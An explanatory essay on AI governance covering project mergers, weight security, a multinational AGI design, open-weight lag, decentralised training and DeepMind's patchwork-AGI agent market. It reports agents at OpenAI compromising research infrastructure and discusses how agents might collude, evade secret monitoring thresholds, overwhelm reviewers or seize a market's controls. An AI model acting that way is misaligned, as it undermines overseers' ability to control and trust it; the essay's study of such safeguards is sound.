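A government could also reduce the number of draws without merging projects. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body might have to approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. The reader thought that regulation this strict would amount to centralisation. Davidson disagreed because several companies would still have the technology, so no single project would control it alone.

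### Whether one project is harder to rob

A developer's most valuable secret is its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Hadshar and Davidson think the weights of a merged project would be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer systems to defend, more money for security and probably help from the government. But it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the separate companies put together, it would have more staff and buildings to protect.

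The reader who proposed the urn gave an example in which an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. If there are three projects and the attacker has a 33% chance against each, the chance of at least one theft is 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, each would have to hold the attacker's chance to about 21%.

Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could provide strong security for several companies or require them to pay for it. Securing them against a powerful state would be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop a well-resourced state's highest-priority operation, and they report that people generally place AI companies at level two or three. China would also have the strongest motive to steal from a merged project, so Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would protect model weights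 better against less capable thieves than against China.

### Whether a merger would slow progress down

Another objection, from a reader, was that merging would slow AI progress massively. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide here, because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it began, whereas AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The reader preferred the example of nuclear fusion. Many groups were working on it in the 1960s and learning quickly, but governments then concentrated funding on one type of reactor and progress became very slow. Someone else replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and other materials, and that this difficulty probably led to centralisation rather than the reverse. Fusion is weak evidence about merging AI projects, because it is a single example and the cause of its slowdown is disputed.

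Management gives a clearer reason to expect delay. The pace of research depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, code, data and priorities, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. When several companies compete, the best-run one can pull ahead. If management quality follows a bell curve, the best of five companies will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and a government has no reliable way to ensure that the best one runs its merged project. One of the note's authors tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow AI than speed it up, but said that a very large gain in compute could change that.

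A slower project would reassure people who mainly fear losing control of AI and worry those who mainly fear that China will build advanced AI first. But the risk of losing control depends on how much care developers take at each level of capability. A merged project that took two extra years because of bureaucracy, and spent none of that time on safety, would only postpone the danger.

### Power over everyone else

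A merged project could be dangerous even if its AI did exactly what its managers wanted. Hadshar and Davidson base their conclusion mainly on this risk, which the racing model leaves out.

Companies that compete for customers have to sell good AI at a reasonable price. A project without Western competitors could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else much less able to compete with it, argue with it or find out what it was doing. It would also have closer ties to the government than any one of several companies could, since rival companies would have to share access to one president. At worst, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent power. Someone might secretly train it to be loyal to them, and few experts outside the project would be able to detect this.

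The designers of a single project could build in safeguards. They could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could require openness and forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But unlike competing companies, a monopoly doesn't have to sell its products to survive. It sells them only because a rule requires it, and a powerful enough monopoly might get the rule changed. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that looked robust enough to prevent this.

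People can use AI to abuse power only if they can control the AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance that misaligned AI ends in disaster at less than 10%, and acknowledge that they haven't modelled how this danger compares with the danger of people abusing power. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was 50%, and that a merger would substantially reduce it, could agree with them about the abuse of power and still favour a merger.

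Having several companies wouldn't guarantee that power stayed divided, either. If AI research accelerated enough, the leader could move so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of the leader and cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best. They also suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as its best.

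At recent rates, with compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms becoming six times more efficient, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. A tenfold gap is then worth

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 24}\approx 0.72\text{ years,}$$

or just under nine months. If software progress became ten times faster while the supply of chips stayed fixed, the same gap would be worth less than seven weeks. The rule would therefore keep the leader's advantage in capability about the same during an intelligence explosion, whereas a rule that let it keep each model to itself for nine months would allow an enormous gap.

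### A project that several countries control

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design meant to keep the benefits of a merger while preventing any one country from controlling the result. The design is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

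The US would have 52% of the votes, so it could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would share 15% of the equity, so if they all sided with the US, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision. Nothing could pass without the US, because everyone else combined would have only 48% of the votes.

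These numbers may have a flaw. The design reserves 23% of the equity for later members, including companies, but gives only countries a vote. If companies bought all of that share and the project counted only countries' votes, the US would have 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. The only check left on the US would then be that it needs five other founders to agree.

Physical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would be hardest to maintain while the AI was running, because the data centres would presumably need usable weights then. A government that seized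 the data centres on its territory would try to disable the kill switches first.

The project's training runs would be perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, so AGI and an intelligence explosion would come sooner. Forethought accepts this in return for a large lead and the ability to stop for a few months at a dangerous moment. The design is tentative, and a slow or incompetent bureaucracy could undo its advantages. Countries could also adopt parts of it without merging any projects. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

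### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began asking for a way to slow down together while remaining separate. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories.

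Their reason was the one in the racing model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all be safer if they slowed down together but each risk defeat by slowing down alone. One signatory, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. His warning also applies to merging, since the government behind a national project would have the same fear.

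The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws agreed. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to pace development together, calling this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But neither President Trump nor Congress rushed to act when the heads of several companies called for regulation in September, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

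Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits with evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

Ord's work on generation times helps explain why the wait could matter. If each generation of AI has to wait at least 60 to 90 days before it works on the next, at most four to six generations fit into a year, however clever the AI becomes. Progress could still be fast if each generation were a large improvement, and companies might try to avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update. But without the rule, a software-driven explosion would keep shortening the generation time. The rule would set a minimum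 without merging any companies.

### Safety or self-interest

David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, or regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies want to protect their position and keep out new competitors. Critics on the left had similar worries. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

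The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that makes every company wait equally long keeps the leader ahead, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. However, in the racing model, a company with honest fears would make the same request because it can't safely slow down alone, so the request is weak evidence of motive. The leading companies' willingness to support rules that would make them lose their lead, such as having to sell older models' weights to rivals, would be better evidence. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would also do little harm to a newcomer until it had nearly caught up.

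If companies made such an agreement privately, they might break antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece in The Patriot Post, dismissed the idea of suspending antitrust law for AI companies as an excuse to form a cartel.

### Whether a few firms can agree more easily than many

Antitrust law exists partly because a few large firms find it easy to cooperate against their customers, and the same thing could help them cooperate on safety. The textbook model of a cartel shows why numbers matter. If n equal firms keep their agreement, each gets 1/n of the profits in every period. A firm that cheats takes all the profits once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a firm values each period at δ times the one before, it prefers to keep the agreement when

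$$\frac{1}{n(1-\delta)}\ge 1,\quad\text{or}\quad \delta\ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

To keep the agreement, two firms need a δ (the weight they give to future payoffs relative to present ones) of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and forty need 0.975. With forty firms, each gets so little from the agreement that only very patient ones would keep it.

This model assumes that cheating gives a firm an advantage for only one period. In AI, a company that secretly carried on for a few months might gain a permanent lead. The others could not then punish it, so even two firms might be unable to trust each other. Having few firms helps only if someone can detect cheating before it becomes decisive. This is a strong argument for permanent inspectors and a long enough wait between generations.

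When one firm is ahead, a pause also preserves its lead, so a laggard has less reason to accept one unless it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Anthropic could, for instance, offer medical or scientific results to a competitor that agreed not to automate its AI research, although a private deal like that might break antitrust law too.

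*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree in advance on what counts as sufficiently dangerous and who decides, though five companies could probably do so sooner than forty. A law would not require every company's consent, but the government would still have to find and inspect them all.

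An agreement among the largest US companies would also not bind anyone else. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, and that Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. If those models became good enough to automate AI research, an agreement that all five companies kept would still only delay an intelligence explosion until someone outside it could start one.

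## Open-weight models and training spread over many sites

The delay might be only a few months. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones (which companies keep on their own servers) by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap may be harder to close than "four months" suggests.

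### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, points out that the gap is a little longer when a model has to work through a long attack on a simulated network. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that a newer model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind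 are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

All of these figures compare only released models. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, open-weight models are two months further behind the AI most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

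Open-weight models also come from a less distributed effort than the name might suggest. Companies like Moonshot and Alibaba train a model themselves and then give it away, so other people get the finished AI but not the research behind it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full recipe for the training data. These models can also be very large. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which is nearly as large, the same week.

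### Training over slow connections

A more thoroughly distributed effort would train models on machines owned by many people. The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, each chip processes some data, calculates small changes to the model's parameters, and combines them with the other chips' changes before it continues. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips may do this several times a second, which requires very fast connections.

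Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second. For a model with 671 billion parameters at 32 bits each, sending and receiving one update would take

$$\frac{2\times(671\times10^{9})\times32}{60\times10^{6}}\approx 716{,}000\text{ seconds},$$

or about eight days. Training such a model takes roughly 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last around 5,000 years.

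Developers get round this by letting each machine work alone for longer and send much less. As of March 2026, the largest model anyone had trained over the internet was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each round worked:

1. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, started from identical copies of the model. Each trained its copy on its own data for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes.
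2. Each participant worked out how its parameters had changed. In every block of 4,096, it kept the 64 largest changes and rounded them to 2 bits. It saved what it had left out and added most of it back in the next round.
3. The participants uploaded these changes to online storage. A checking program tested some of them to see whether they improved the model, and chose which to accept.
4. Everyone downloaded the accepted changes, averaged them and applied them, so that all the copies were identical again.

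Each change took 14 bits to send, because 12 more bits recorded its position in the block. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this cut the data by a factor of

$$\frac{4096\times32}{64\times14}\approx146.$$

Sharing only once every 30 steps cut communication by a further factor of 30. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. Prime Intellect's earlier training run over the internet, INTELLECT-1, reached 82% with a model one seventh the size.

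Slow connections therefore waste little time now, but the shortcuts can make training less effective. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight was like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Covenant-72B still scored a respectable 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark thought people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

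Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites, because most of the machines only have to attempt problems and send back their answers. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, but trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

### Many sites with one owner

Large companies can use the same methods, and their faster connections make the job much easier. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and got over 96% of the speed of a single site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calculates that, with ordinary methods, two data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model would need a link of 198 billion bits a second to keep their chips busy 95% of the time. The paper's method reduces this to 3.3 billion, and adding compression reduces it to 0.84 billion.

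Companies are interested in training across many sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity and cooling in one place, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes centrally controlled training across many sites from community projects with no central control. A company that trains a model at a dozen sites is still running a monolithic project, and its managers can stop work at all of them with one order. But a foreign government trying to sabotage the project would have to hit a dozen targets, so one of the reasons a giant firm is easier to stop would no longer apply.

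### The distance to a frontier run

Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of data. Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. The table compares this with other runs, using Epoch AI's estimates for the commercial models. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is speculative.

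| Model | Who trained it | Calculations | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Participants over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B | Participants over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 |
| Marin 535B | Open research project | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 185 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (open-weight) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 86 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 24 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

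The largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers would have to contribute an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to train something like GPT-4 in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, which is worth about $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10²⁷ calculations. But Bitcoin pays its participants in a currency they can sell, and an AI network would need an equally good way to reward its own.

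Marin, which began at Stanford University, distributes its research instead of its hardware. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), it used 11 Nvidia systems, each with 72 chips, for about three months. The team published its code, data recipe and results as it worked, including failed experiments. Before the main run, it trained four smaller models, noticed a sign that training might become unstable, and fixed the problem. These tests took only about 1% of the main run's compute. Forty groups that worked this way wouldn't have to repeat one another's failures, as secretive companies do, but they would still have far fewer chips for experiments.

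### Who gains when AI gets more efficient

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that a gain in efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more people afford a given capability. The performance effect gives everyone more capability for the same money, so the largest spender is the first to reach each new level. In their model, an investment of i dollars produces a performance of

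$$p=f_a\left(f_h(i)\right),$$

where f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Better chips improve the first and better algorithms the second.

The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More recently, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2026, about six and a half months after Grok 4 scored 147 with an estimated 86 times as much training compute. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, which would exaggerate the improvement. The performance effect also appeared over those months, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 154 by December 2025.

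A large spender's advantage shrinks if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps there. But in direct contests such as chess, a slightly better program wins consistently. AI research has no obvious ceiling yet, but some dangers may have one. A model good enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen remains dangerous even if a company elsewhere has a better one.

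### If a large project finds a much more efficient AI

Suppose a frontier company's AI discovers how to train models with a thousandth of the compute. A model that used to take 10²⁶ calculations now takes 10²³, about a fifth of what Covenant-72B used. At the price that a commenter gave in the discussion of Byrnes's small-team scenario, that would cost around $67,000. If the company spends 10²⁶ calculations as before, it gets a model that would previously have taken 10²⁹, which is close to the size of the national project that Berg and Ho imagined. (This assumes that the method works equally well at every scale. If it helps only large training runs, the company gets most of the benefit.)

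If the company publishes the method, thousands of groups can train a model as good as the previous frontier model. The company is still ahead because it can train a better model and run far more copies. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leader could use this advantage for defence, such as finding and fixing security flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. That would work less well against biological weapons, since even a very good model may not quickly find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker one. If the new models can automate AI research, many groups could also start an intelligence explosion, though the company would probably do so first.

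Theft could be better or worse than publication, depending on what the thief takes. A thief who steals only the model's weights can run the model but may not know how to train a better one. The training method is useful on any chips the thief has, and an employee might be able to take the main idea just by remembering it. A thief with a lot of computing power, such as a rival state, therefore gains the most. The company might not notice the theft, and could then pause to test its AI while relying on a lead it no longer has.

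If the company keeps the method secret, its competitors have to make up a thousandfold difference. If they gain sixfold a year, that takes nearly four years, which could be long enough for a software-driven explosion to start and finish inside one firm. The firm would also be harder to notice, because a training run of 10²³ calculations is a thousand times smaller than the 10²⁶ threshold in some AI laws. But two companies often make the same discovery, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with 3-SAT, so the secret might not last that long.

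### A four-month lag during an explosion

Suppose a closed model makes AI research ten times as fast, and open-weight developers are four months behind. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as would take 40 months at today's pace, which is slightly more than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. If the open-weight developers then speed up tenfold as well, they stay four calendar months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large as before.

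The lag would stay at four months only if the followers sped up as much as the leader had, and they might not, because they have fewer chips. If they sped up only threefold, they would fall behind by another seven months of progress at today's pace every month. The gap could also grow if companies kept their best research models for internal use, because open-weight developers can't learn from the answers of a model they can't use.

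At ten times today's pace, the leader would make four months of progress in about 12 days, so a follower would have to match each advance within about 12 days to keep the gap in ability at its present size. That would be very hard, because training alone can take much longer: Marin's run took about three months. A follower could start training before it saw the leader's model, but it would then have to find the same improvements independently.

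Past trends are a poor guide to whether the lag will shrink. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the trend on one benchmark to a gap of zero on that date. It also warned that the average lag across 18 measures was just under five months and wasn't shrinking. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

Mozilla used METR's data on how long a task AI can complete and put the lag at 4.4 months. The task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the open models would catch up in

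$$\frac{4.4/5.5}{1/3.9-1/5.5}\approx 11\text{ months}.$$

However, if METR's more recent figure of 3.6 months for the best public models is right, open models will slowly fall further behind unless they speed up too.

### Stopping an effort with no centre

Training over the internet isn't necessarily hard to notice. The participants in Covenant-72B registered on a public blockchain, and the project released its model. The training run would also have been fairly easy to interrupt, because participants exchanged data through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. A project that expected opposition could use several providers or connect its participants directly, and a government would then have to find them one by one. Epoch AI notes that many plans for regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind training in large data centres.

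Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think governments should act before that changes. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a ban on research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. They point out that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train useful language models on specialised chips. Another breakthrough might make it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then need much more intrusive controls, and those controls would fail sooner. Nobody knows whether AI is one breakthrough or five away from building smarter AI by itself, so Yudkowsky and Soares consider better algorithms as deadly as better chips.

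They accept that no law can stop people thinking about algorithms in private, but they expect that a ban on publishing them would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They expect that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. Research would at least become much slower without conferences, salaries and academic funding.

The 99.9% is a guess, but the access effect supports the argument for acting early. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability. Research done by AI makes the ban harder to enforce, because anyone who could download a model as good as the one behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm could search for efficient AI algorithms without colleagues or funding, although testing the results would still take chips. At the current lag between closed and open-weight models, such a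 model might be available within a year or so. A ban that covered only publication would also let the largest companies continue in secret, so the ban would need inspectors inside them.

### Scrutiny and checks on power

Supporters of open development think secrecy is the greater danger. David Siegel, founder of Open Athena, which supports Marin, argues that nobody should build frontier AI "inside a black box". Outsiders can study an open-weight model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, whereas METR had to let Anthropic remove evidence from its public report. Marin allows closer scrutiny than most open-weight projects because people can also examine the data and decisions behind the model. It is much harder to tell from the weights alone whether someone has trained a model to be secretly loyal to them.

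Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that the same freedom lets people remove a model's safeguards. A developer also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Pilz and colleagues would prefer companies to give the weights of their most advanced models only to responsible researchers. That would allow outside scrutiny without letting everyone use the model, but the company or a regulator would have to decide who counts as responsible.

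Open-weight models can also limit a company's power by giving its customers an alternative. Mozilla compares this to its own history of offering an alternative when one company tried to control access to the web. It reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. As long as the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones, a company that overcharges its customers or cuts them off can expect to lose many of them. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, those customers would be choosing between models about as far apart in capability as GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.

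## General intelligence spread across many agents

Customers can send each task to whichever model or agent does it well enough at the lowest price. Some researchers think AI as generally capable as a person could first emerge from this kind of trade, as a network of limited agents with no single owner or location. An intelligence explosion in such a network would be more like the economy-wide growth Hanson expected than a takeoff inside one firm. No government could stop it by closing one company's data centres.

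### Research as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described an early version of this idea called Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Some services develop other services, which speeds up AI progress. Drexler reasons that AI will gradually automate the tasks people do, including those in AI research, and so will automate more and more of the research that leads to further automation.

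Yudkowsky expected the cycle of AI improving AI to happen inside one system that rewrites its own program. In Drexler's version, one service might look for better model designs while another adjusts training settings and a third tests the results. None of them has to modify itself or have long-term goals. Drexler thinks a self-modifying agent would be harder to build and would offer little that a collection of services couldn't.

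Drexler's model is meant to be safer because developers can test a service before they release it, and the service doesn't change afterwards. Drexler would let basic research run fast with little human guidance, and have people supervise the services that act on the world. But a software-driven intelligence explosion needs only fast basic research, so the model would not slow one down. Treating research as the harmless part was also optimistic, given that agents at OpenAI compromised the company's own research infrastructure in 2026.

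In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that this kind of improvement has begun. One example predates language models. Researchers used to work out by hand the formulas for adjusting each new family of neural networks. Once software did this for them, many more people could build such networks. The field sped up, even though no program improved itself.

### Whether the services would stay separate

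The main criticism of Drexler's proposal comes from *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019), which argues that a powerful service is hard to make safe, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. For example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing about them, and couldn't see how separate services would divide that work. Something would also have to coordinate the services on unfamiliar tasks. This coordinator would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, so it would look a lot like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

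Ngo also expected companies to take people out of the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. The separate services might then merge into one system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler's report contains a partial reply. A system can know a great deal without having broad aims. For example, a translation service could draw on chemistry, history and philosophy only to translate. The coordinator could itself be a group of bounded services. Ngo anticipated this last point and thought the disagreement would then be about whether a divided coordinator could keep up with a unified one.

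Drexler and Ngo were both partly right about what came next. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Many readers had pictured a separate model trained from scratch for each task. AI companies instead use one general model for many tasks, as Ngo's efficiency argument would suggest. But they often give it a narrow job, such as monitoring a training run, so the work is still organised roughly as Drexler expected. The boundaries between jobs are weaker, though, because a modern model that translates documents may stay within its job only because of its training, instructions and permissions, whereas a translation program from 2019 wasn't capable of hacking into anything.

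### How a patchwork could become general

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind extend the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their hypothesis, patchwork AGI, is that general ability arises from many limited agents working together, without any single general system.

The paper's example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results into a summary.

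Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to grow mainly because the best models are too expensive for most tasks. Li and Bye's estimates support this, since the same hardware can do far more hours of work with a cheap model. Agents also need common standards for finding and using one another's skills. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects AI systems to data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as the agents' own abilities. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, as reorganising work around electricity once was, but it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards if connecting them becomes almost free.

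Ability could also jump suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the program that splits up tasks and assigns the parts. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the orchestrator often picks a poor agent, so each step works 90% of the time. The chance of finishing the task is

$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.5\%.$$

If a new orchestrator picks better agents and raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the chance becomes

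$$0.99^{50}\approx 61\%.$$

The network goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding, even though none of the agents has improved. (The numbers are invented, and real agents can often notice a failed step and try again, which would make the jump smaller.)

The patchwork could include people. Tomašev and colleagues would count a system as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents set the goals and hired people only for physical jobs or narrow expert work.

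So far this is a hypothesis with illustrations, and one of its premises is now weaker. The case that no single agent was close to general included the observation that most models couldn't complete software tasks longer than three hours. By November 2026, METR's figure for the best public models had reached 27 hours. One company's model might therefore become general before any network of limited agents does. Even then, many such models working together could do things that none could do alone, so people would still have to govern the network.

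### Why one test would miss it

A developer can test a new model before releasing it. That doesn't work for a network, because its abilities depend on which agents work together and how. If there are 100 kinds of agent, the number of possible teams of five different kinds is

$$\binom{100}{5}=75{,}287{,}520.$$

Testing each team for one minute would take 143 years, and the agents would change in that time. The tests would also cover only one way of organising each team.

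Tomašev and colleagues think there may be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives. They suggest tracking several trends, such as how difficult a task the best teams can complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate with each other, and look for stable groups that exchange a lot of information and might be turning into an "intelligence core". Mapping would be difficult because agents can copy themselves, delete copies or act through others. It also requires someone who can see the whole network, and if the network has many owners, each may see only its own part.

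### Rules for a market of agents

Their solution is to have agents trade services in a supervised market, separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They propose four layers of protection, on the assumption that any one of them could fail:

- **Market rules.** Every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log records what it does. Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous.
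- **Standards for each agent.** An agent has to resist manipulation, follow safety rules and shut down reliably before it can enter the market.
- **Monitoring.** Independent inspectors and automated systems look for collusion, sudden gains in ability and concentrations of computing power. They keep some of their warning thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them.
- **Outside regulation.** Law and insurance make someone pay for harm, and regulators stop any group of agents from acquiring too much compute or power.

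Fees and bonds would discourage some harmful behavior. An agent that filled a shared database with duplicates would pay a high fee, because duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond and lose it if an independent AI found that the agent had behaved maliciously or negligently.

The bond only works if the inspectors are good at detecting misconduct. Suppose an agent gains G if it gets away with something and loses a bond of B if it is caught, which happens with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay when

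$$B>\frac{1-q}{q}\,G.$$

To deter cheating, the bond has to be larger than the gain from cheating if inspectors catch half of all cases, and more than nine times the gain if they catch a tenth. No bond would deter an agent that expected to take control of the market, since it could take the money back.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so is a possible escape route. Agents could overwhelm human reviewers with requests. Careful agents may be slower and more expensive than careless ones, so agents with safety certificates would have to earn higher prices. The registry and the circuit breakers also need a central operator, and whoever took over that operator could disable the safeguards or turn them against others.

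The most basic problem is getting agents to join the market. Companies already run agents on the open internet, and people with open-weight models could stay outside the market unless a government found them.

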